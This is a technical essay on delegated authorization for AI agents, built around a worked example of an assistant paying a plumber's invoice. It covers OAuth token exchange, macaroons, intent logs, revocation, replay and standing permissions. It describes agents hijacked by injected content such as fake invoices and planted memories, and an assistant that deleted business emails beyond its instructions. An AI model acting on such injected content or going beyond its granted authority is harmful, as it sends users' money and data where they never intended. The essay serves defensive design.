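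The second check is for a subagent that received a reasonable task but then read something that hijacked it. The classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions before the main agent gets the results. If it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them. The review comes too late to stop a deletion or a payment, so it mainly helps the main agent avoid relying on a hijacked subagent's work. The subagent's actions do also go through Claude Code's usual checks as they happen. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for either check.

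Users can also restrict a subagent's tools. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that the main agent's auto mode overrides the subagent's own permission mode. To ensure that a subagent reviews code without changing it, the user should therefore give it only tools that can't make changes.

The first check would do little for Dana's payment, because the classifier still has no access to the email that the account number came from. The check also works only if one runtime has both Dana's message and the instruction to the second agent. If another company runs the payments agent, that company may have only the assistant's instruction and a token.

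### Who acted for whom

OAuth has a standard way to record such a chain. Token Exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service. The payments agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the agent. If it sends only the subject token, the new token allows impersonation, and the bank can't tell the agent from Dana. If it sends both, the server can issue a token that identifies both Dana and the agent, which is called delegation in the standard.

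For Dana's payment, the main part of a delegation token could look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "payments.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` (subject) is Dana. The outer `act` (actor) is the payments agent, which is making the request now, and the `act` nested inside it is the assistant, which acted earlier. Each further exchange can add another layer. A separate field, `may_act`, can name a party allowed to act for Dana, so the server can refuse to issue a token to an agent she never approved.

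The bank learns from the token whose account the request concerns, which agent is calling and which agent handed it the work, but not what Dana asked of the assistant or what the assistant asked of the payments agent. The token would be identical if the assistant had ordered a payment to the electricity company.

The bank can't make much use of the history either. Jones and colleagues require it to base access decisions only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". So under the standard, the bank can't refuse a payment on the grounds that it distrusts the assistant.

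A June draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), would let services consider earlier actors when making decisions. It sets rules for extending the chain at each exchange, and in its stronger versions each agent signs a proof of its own step. Liu and colleagues' Agent Operation Authorization draft also provides for a delegation chain. But a service may have good reasons to hide part of the chain. In an example from Prasad and colleagues, a bank passes large payments through six internal services, and each service learns only which one called it, because the full chain would expose the bank's controls. Prasad and colleagues also warn that a valid chain doesn't show that a request is safe or that the recipient's policy allows it.

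### Narrowing a payment right twice

Naming each agent in a chain doesn't limit what the last one can do. Limiting it requires attenuation, which means each agent passes on less authority than it received. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. In slightly simplified form, the signatures are

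*s₀ = HMAC(K, id)*

*sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)*

Here *K* is a secret key that only the issuing service has, *id* is the identifier and *cᵢ* is the *i*th caveat. Each signature is the key for computing the next one, and the macaroon contains only the latest signature.

Suppose the bank gives Dana's assistant a macaroon for payments from her current account. The assistant limits the amount and passes the macaroon to the payments agent, which restricts it to the payee before calling the bank tool.

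| Who acts | What the macaroon now allows | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| The bank issues it | Any payment from Dana's current account | *s₀* = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
| The assistant adds a caveat | Payments of up to £180 | *s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, "amount ≤ 180.00") |
| The payments agent adds a caveat | Payments of up to £180 to one account | *s₂* = HMAC(*s₁*, "payee = GB00TEST00000012345678") |

The bank tool sends the bank the identifier, both caveats and *s₂*. The bank starts from *K*, recalculates all three signatures and compares the last one with *s₂*. It then checks the requested payment against each caveat. A payment of £1,800 fails the first caveat, and one of £90 to the electricity company fails the second.

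The tool can't remove the payee caveat, because it would need *s₁*, which it can't recover from *s₂*. Adding "amount ≤ 500.00" wouldn't raise the £180 limit, since every caveat must hold. But each caveat restricts only the programs that receive the macaroon afterwards. The payments agent still has *s₁*, so it could pay someone else up to £180, and the assistant still has *s₀*.

Only the bank can check the signature, because the check requires *K*. A macaroon also works for anyone who has a copy, until its caveats no longer hold. The £180 limit applies to each payment, so two agents with copies could spend £360 between them unless the bank kept a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a server that reserves money against both a per-payment limit and an overall limit before it issues a single-use credential. The server reserves the money in one indivisible step, so two agents can't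 both claim it.

A macaroon can also require fresh evidence from someone else, which Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. For example, the bank could require confirmation from an app on Dana's phone. The app would issue a second, short-lived macaroon, and the payments agent would have to send both. This would bring Dana back into the decision, if the app showed her the payee and the amount. The bank should add this caveat itself, because nothing forces the assistant to add it.

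### Staying under the limit and staying on the task

Attenuation works well when a task needs less authority than the first agent has. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. If the agent had passed on a read-only credential, the payment would have failed.

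Dana's task requires a payment, so her payments agent needs authority to make one. Suppose it has the macaroon with the £180 limit but still has to find the right payee.

| What the payments agent tries to do | Within the £180 limit? | What Dana wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the plumber £180 | Yes | Yes |
| Pay an electricity bill of £90 | Yes | No |
| Pay £180 to the account on a fake invoice | Yes | No |
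| Pay the plumber £195 after he corrects the invoice | No | Possibly |

The limit caps the damage even if the payments agent is dishonest, but it doesn't make the agent serve Dana's purpose. IntentCap's rule that each lease must stay within what the user authorised is the same kind of cap.

More caveats can bring the limit on permissions closer to the user's purpose. If the assistant added a caveat naming the payee before the hand-over, the electricity payment would fail. But a caveat with an account number copied from a fake invoice would restrict the payment to the fraudster's account. The bank also has to be able to check each caveat. It can check an amount or an account number, but not whether a payment is "for the March repairs". Surapani and colleagues conclude that designers still lack a way to describe a task that is precise enough for programs and clear enough for users.

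### Reading the instruction back

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pass on some of the purpose as well. It extends OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth, and uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two, sets conditions such as an expiry time, and can summarize the agent's goal.

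The delegation token could therefore contain "pay the plumber's March invoice", although RFC 8693 defines no field for such an instruction. But South and colleagues expect the summary mainly to help a service direct the agent to the right place. They want ordinary code to enforce exact limits on resources, such as which files an agent may read. They treat plain-language limits as guidance because a model can misinterpret them.

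One proposal is that when one agent instructs another, the second agent should restate the permission it was given. For example, a user asks a project-management agent for some financial data. That agent forwards the request to an accounting agent, with a description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation in exact terms, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves the interpretation, and the system logs it.

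The read-back could catch a misunderstanding before anything happens, but its chance of doing so depends heavily on who approves it. Suppose the payments agent replies, "One payment of £180 to this account, for the March invoice." If the assistant is the approver, it will check the reply against its own instruction and probably miss any mistake it made there. Dana could compare the reply with what she meant, but she would have to answer another prompt and might not recognise the account number. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may overlook subtle errors when a model turns plain language into rules. They also warn that an injection could get the model to write or accept rules broader than the user intended.

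### What the intent chain shows before and after a payment

A log can at least help someone find out later where an instruction changed. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March, describes such a log. Its "intent chain" records the content that agents pass along, not what the user wants.

Each agent adds an entry with a hash of the text it received and a hash of the text it produced, and signs the entry. Filters between agents do the same. The output hash of one entry must match the input hash of the next:

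| Who adds the entry | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Hash of Dana's request | Hash of the instruction to the payments agent |
| Filter that checks the amount | Hash of that instruction | Same hash, if the filter changes nothing |
| Payments agent | Hash of that instruction | Hash of the call to the bank tool |

The entries go into a log that allows additions but no changes. The token contains only the log's address and the Merkle root, a single hash computed from all the entries. If anyone alters an entry, the root computed from the log no longer matches the one in the token.

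Before the payment, the bank can check the token's signature and confirm that it contains a root. It can also look up what kinds of entries the log has, for example to require that ordinary code checked the instruction at some point. The draft describes full verification as unnecessary at the time of a request, but this conflicts with its table of risk levels, which calls for full verification of deletions and transfers. If the bank did this for Dana's payment, it could confirm that all the signatures are valid and that each entry connects to the next. But the log contains only hashes, so the bank still couldn't read Dana's request or compare it with the payment.

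After the payment, an investigator who has the archived token, the log and the original texts can find the step where, say, £180 became £1,800, and identify who signed that entry. An agent's operator then can't credibly blame a later filter for the agent's output. The investigator can also rerun a rule-based filter on the same text to check that it worked as recorded. These checks depend on someone having kept the texts, because the log doesn't store them.

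The matching rule works for text that passes straight from one agent to the next. It is less clear how the payments agent should record an invoice that it fetched itself and combined with the assistant's instruction. The first entry can include a hash of Dana's request, but the assistant signs that entry, not Dana, so the log can prove only what the assistant recorded.

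## When does a true record of the user's wishes go out of date?

Even a word-for-word record of Dana's request shows only what she wanted when she made it. Suppose that at nine in the morning she uses her bank's app to approve one payment of £180 to the plumber, which the assistant is to make that day. Her approval is genuine and accurate, but she may no longer want the payment by the time the assistant makes it.

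| What changes | In Dana's case | Main remedy | What the remedy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mind | At noon the boiler he repaired breaks down again, and she wants to hold the money back | Expiry, or withdrawing the permission | Anything the assistant does before she tells someone |
| The world | The plumber sends a corrected invoice for £140 | Checking again just before the payment | Facts that the check can't look up |
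| The task ends | The assistant pays him, but its older bank token still lets it pay anyone | Permission for one use or one task | Tasks with no clear end |
| The setting | The bank's reply gets lost, so the assistant sends the approved payment again | A single-use number, and a link to one payee and task | A payment that was wrong from the start |

### Withdrawing a permission

Expiry is the simplest remedy because it works without any further message, even if the assistant has been hijacked. For an open mandate, which lets an agent buy things while the user is away, AP2 recommends the shortest life that allows the agent to finish the task. But the expiry field is optional, and someone has to guess how long the user will want the purchase. An hour is plenty for Dana's invoice, but one of AP2's examples is an agent that buys a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take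 months.

If Dana changes her mind sooner, somebody has to cancel the permission. OAuth's standard for this, RFC 7009, dates from 2013. The client sends a token to the authorization server, which makes it invalid. Servers must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. This works well when an honest app signs its user out. But if Dana no longer trusts the assistant, she can't rely on it to send the request, so she has to cancel the permission through her bank's own list of connected apps. Even then, a resource server that checks tokens by their signature alone may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

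The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standards address the delay by letting one service notify others of an event, such as the end of a login session or a change of password. Each recipient decides how to respond. The standard events concern accounts, sessions and devices, so a service has no standard event to send when Dana no longer wants to pay a particular invoice.

AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes mandates as long-lived and says the shopping agent should let users manage active ones alongside the related tasks. It also recommends notifying users even when the agent works alone. It doesn't describe a message for telling a merchant or payment company that the user has withdrawn a mandate. Dana would have to cancel through the agent, and a dishonest agent could keep using the mandate until it expired.

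Whether she can cancel only the plumber's payment depends on how narrow the permission was. If it covered that payment alone, she could withdraw it without affecting anything else, but withdrawing the bank token would stop all the other payments too.

### Between the check and the payment

Dana knows when she changes her mind, but she may not know that the plumber has corrected his invoice. If the assistant reads the invoice at nine, a correction arrives at eleven and the assistant pays at noon without checking again, it has relied on an out-of-date invoice. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In older software, the usual example is an attacker who swaps a file after a program checks it and before the program opens it.

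*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of the problem in agents driven by language models. Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and weren't about prompt injection. They read through the correct sequence of calls for each and found 56 in which one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. This figure counts opportunities for error, not successful attacks. It is unsurprisingly high, since most useful tasks involve reading something and then acting on it.

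They tried three remedies with GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Plans with a gap fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | A model marks risky pairs of tools in advance, and the runtime stops the agent and alerts the user when such a pair comes up | Detected 14% of the gaps in the agent's own plans |
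| Fusing tools | The runtime carries out both calls as a single operation | In a messaging test, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Using all three cut the share of runs with a gap from 12% to 8% and shortened the gap by 95%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 plans out of 66. It may include only the gaps that the monitor noticed, since the monitor's 14% of 55 would be about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. If so, most of the gaps remained even with all three in use.

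Shortening the gap is the more convincing result, but it removes the time in which the model would have read the first tool's output. If the runtime fused "read the invoice" with "pay it", the money would leave before anything had checked the invoice. Fusing makes more sense when ordinary code can do the comparison, for example by paying only if the latest invoice is still for £180. Rewriting the request also has a drawback, because the agent then works from a model's version of what Dana said.

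A gap of 1.7 seconds is also short compared with the time people take to respond. Dana might answer an approval request three hours after the assistant sent it, so the assistant should check before it asks and again after she answers.

Agents that operate a web browser face this problem at every click, since a page can change after the agent has decided where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the live page with the one the agent planned from, immediately before each action. The comparison covers content, such as altered text or new buttons, and layout, such as a button that has moved or is covered by an overlay. If something relevant has changed, the agent pauses and the user gets a notice. Deciding what is relevant is difficult, because a rotating advertisement also changes the page. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026),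 a review from July, lists only two papers on agents acting on outdated pages, although it reports that this flaw affects ten open-source browser agents and many real websites.

AP2 has a check of this kind for purchases. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the merchant to compare the hash of the order with the latest version of the order.

The plumber's correction wouldn't appear on any web page or in any bank record, so the assistant would have to search Dana's mailbox again. That gives strangers another chance to mislead it, since a fraudster could send a fake "correction" with a new account number. The runtime can limit this risk by letting new evidence stop a payment but not change it. A fake correction would then delay the plumber's payment, and a real one would return the decision to Dana.

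### Permissions that outlast the task

Once the assistant has paid the plumber, it no longer needs permission to pay him. The simplest solution is a permission that works only once, like IntentCap's lease for creating a single GitHub issue. Auth0's method instead deletes the agent's permission when the task ends. Dana's original bank token has neither limit, so if a fake invoice arrives in June, the assistant will still be able to pay it.

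It is often unclear when a task has ended. "Pay this invoice" ends when the bank confirms the payment, but "sort things out with the plumber" might include a second visit, a refund or next winter's boiler service. If the agent decides when it has finished, an attacker who misleads the agent can keep the task open. A time limit set outside the agent prevents that, though it may cut off a legitimate task that takes longer than usual.

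According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent stores the signed receipt for a successful purchase and reduces what the open mandate allows, "often preventing future presentations entirely". The agent does this in its own records, but the conditions the user signed stay the same, so a merchant who receives the mandate later can't tell from the document that the agent has already used it.

A mandate can also cover repeated payments. AP2's documentation includes an example that allows one payment a month, up to 12 times, and a separate condition can limit the total amount. Applying either limit requires keeping track of earlier payments. The user approves once instead of up to 12 times, but by the last payment that approval may be almost a year old.

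### One approval used twice

Agents commonly retry a request when they get no answer. If the bank's confirmation gets lost and the assistant sends the £180 payment again, the plumber could receive £360 on a single approval. An attacker might also copy the mandate from a log and resend it, or present it somewhere Dana never meant it to apply. Both are forms of replay, which means using a genuine authorization in a way the user didn't approve.

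Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied replay in AP2, then at version 0.1, in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026). That version had signatures and expiry times but didn't require anyone to keep a record of which mandates an agent had already used. Its text also listed "Mandate-Merchant Matching" and "Temporal Gaps" as risks for each company to consider.

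Lan and colleagues propose a verifier that sits between agents and merchants:

1. It checks the mandate's signature and age.
2. It computes a hash of the setting in which the request arrives and compares it with the one in the signed mandate.
3. It looks up the mandate's nonce, a number that is valid for one use, and marks it as used. It does both in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.
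4. If every check passes, it forwards the request.

The hash in the second step is

*H = SHA-256(task ∥ agent ∥ merchant ∥ scope)*

where ∥ means joining the values together. If an agent presents Dana's approval to another merchant or for another task, the hash comes out differently.

In a simulation with a mock merchant, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks. Adding only the nonce stopped repeats in the same setting but not misuse in another, while adding only the hash stopped misuse in another setting but not repeats in the same one. With both, the verifier stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate requests. The perfect score is unsurprising because the attacks were exactly the kinds these checks detect, but the more useful finding is that neither check can replace the other.

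The verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. In the detailed breakdown, which totals 3.7 milliseconds, checking the signature took 2.5. Any verifier has to do that check, so the two new checks added only about 1.2 milliseconds.

The study's storage estimate is less reliable. The list of used nonces stopped growing at about 12 megabytes, but the test lasted only ten seconds, so the list could never contain more than 100,000 entries. The verifier has to remember each nonce for as long as the mandate is valid, which is 60 seconds in the study's design but an hour in AP2's sample open mandates. At the same rate, an hour of nonces would need roughly 4 gigabytes, which a payment company could still manage easily.

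An honest retry looks the same as an attack to the verifier, which marks the nonce as used before it forwards the request. If the merchant's system then fails, the approval has been used up even though no payment was made. Dana would have to approve the payment again, which is better than paying twice. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks can't help if an injection leads the agent to obtain a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

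Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on 28 April, according to PPC Land. This version requires much of the information that binds a mandate to its setting, including the links to one order and one agent's key. An agent that writes a closed mandate must also include a hash of the open mandate it relies on. AP2 checks this chain of mandates using a format described in *Delegate SD-JWT* (2026), an IETF draft. The sample closed mandates also include a nonce and name their intended recipient.

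Version 0.2 is weaker on single use. The shopping agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates. Preventing double spending therefore depends first on the agent, which AP2 otherwise tells everyone to treat as a potential attacker. The security page assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning its language model. This is probably a mistake, since the implementation page suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

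### Rules saved for later

People write standing rules so that the rules will outlast a task. It is hard to tell how much someone meant to allow, especially if they created the rule with a single click.

In 2017, Android asked the user for a permission the first time an app needed it, and an approval then lasted indefinitely. In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, Micinski, Votipka and colleagues showed 961 people slides of a made-up app in use and asked whether they expected it to access the microphone, location or contacts next. People were much more likely to expect access straight after a related action, such as pressing a button, than in the background. Seeing the app use something after a button press didn't lead them to expect background use later. A permission request when the app first opened made them more likely to expect both kinds of access.

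Micinski and colleagues also examined 150 popular apps. The apps used the camera and microphone almost only in response to the user, but used contacts and location both in response to the user and in the background. A single permission for location would therefore cover both access that people expect and access that they don't. The researchers recommend asking separately about background use, perhaps when the app first starts.

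By the same reasoning, if Dana presses "Pay" under one invoice, she probably doesn't expect the assistant to pay the next one while she is asleep. The survey is only indirect evidence for this, because it was about phone sensors and measured what people expect an app to do, which may not be what they want it to do.

Standing permissions have become common in coding agents. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two percent had used the mode that bypasses prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

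Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule has one this broad. A developer who only wanted to stop approving the same test script may have given the agent permission to run any program.

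Auto mode ignores such rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, but it leaves them in the settings file. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, perhaps months after the user wrote them. Anthropic published its figures to argue for auto mode over manual approval, and they don't measure how many of these rules people still want.

Claude Code could show when and during which task the user wrote each rule, and when the rule last took effect. Users would still have to read the list, so having rules expire after a period without use would probably help more.

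### Preferences the assistant remembers

A saved rule has fixed wording, but assistants also keep notes about their users, which the assistant's model often writes. Suppose that in January Dana says, "Just pay repair bills as they come, I'm swamped this month." The assistant saves this as "Dana likes to pay repair bills immediately". By April the note is out of date, but nothing in it shows this because the assistant left out "this month".

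Agents can give such notes too much weight, as Liao and colleagues found in 2026 with the old preference for four bags.

The assistant may also remember a preference the user never had. It might save a supplier's preferred payment method as Dana's, or treat approvals she gave because she was tired as evidence of what she likes. An attacker can also plant a memory, as Li and colleagues did when they tested ToolFence.

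If the runtime stored each memory with its date, source and original wording, the assistant could at least distinguish what Dana said from what it inferred or read. The date is only a rough guide to whether a memory still holds. A preference for vegetarian food might last for decades, while Dana's preference about repair bills lasted a month. As with other inferences, the assistant can use memories to decide what to propose, but it should need something current from Dana before moving any money.

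Unlike permissions, which should lapse unless Dana renews them, prohibitions should stay in force until she lifts them. If the assistant loses her instruction "never pay someone new without asking me", it can do more than she allowed, like the assistant that deleted business emails after compaction. If Dana forgets to lift a prohibition, the assistant will at worst ask an unnecessary question or leave something undone.
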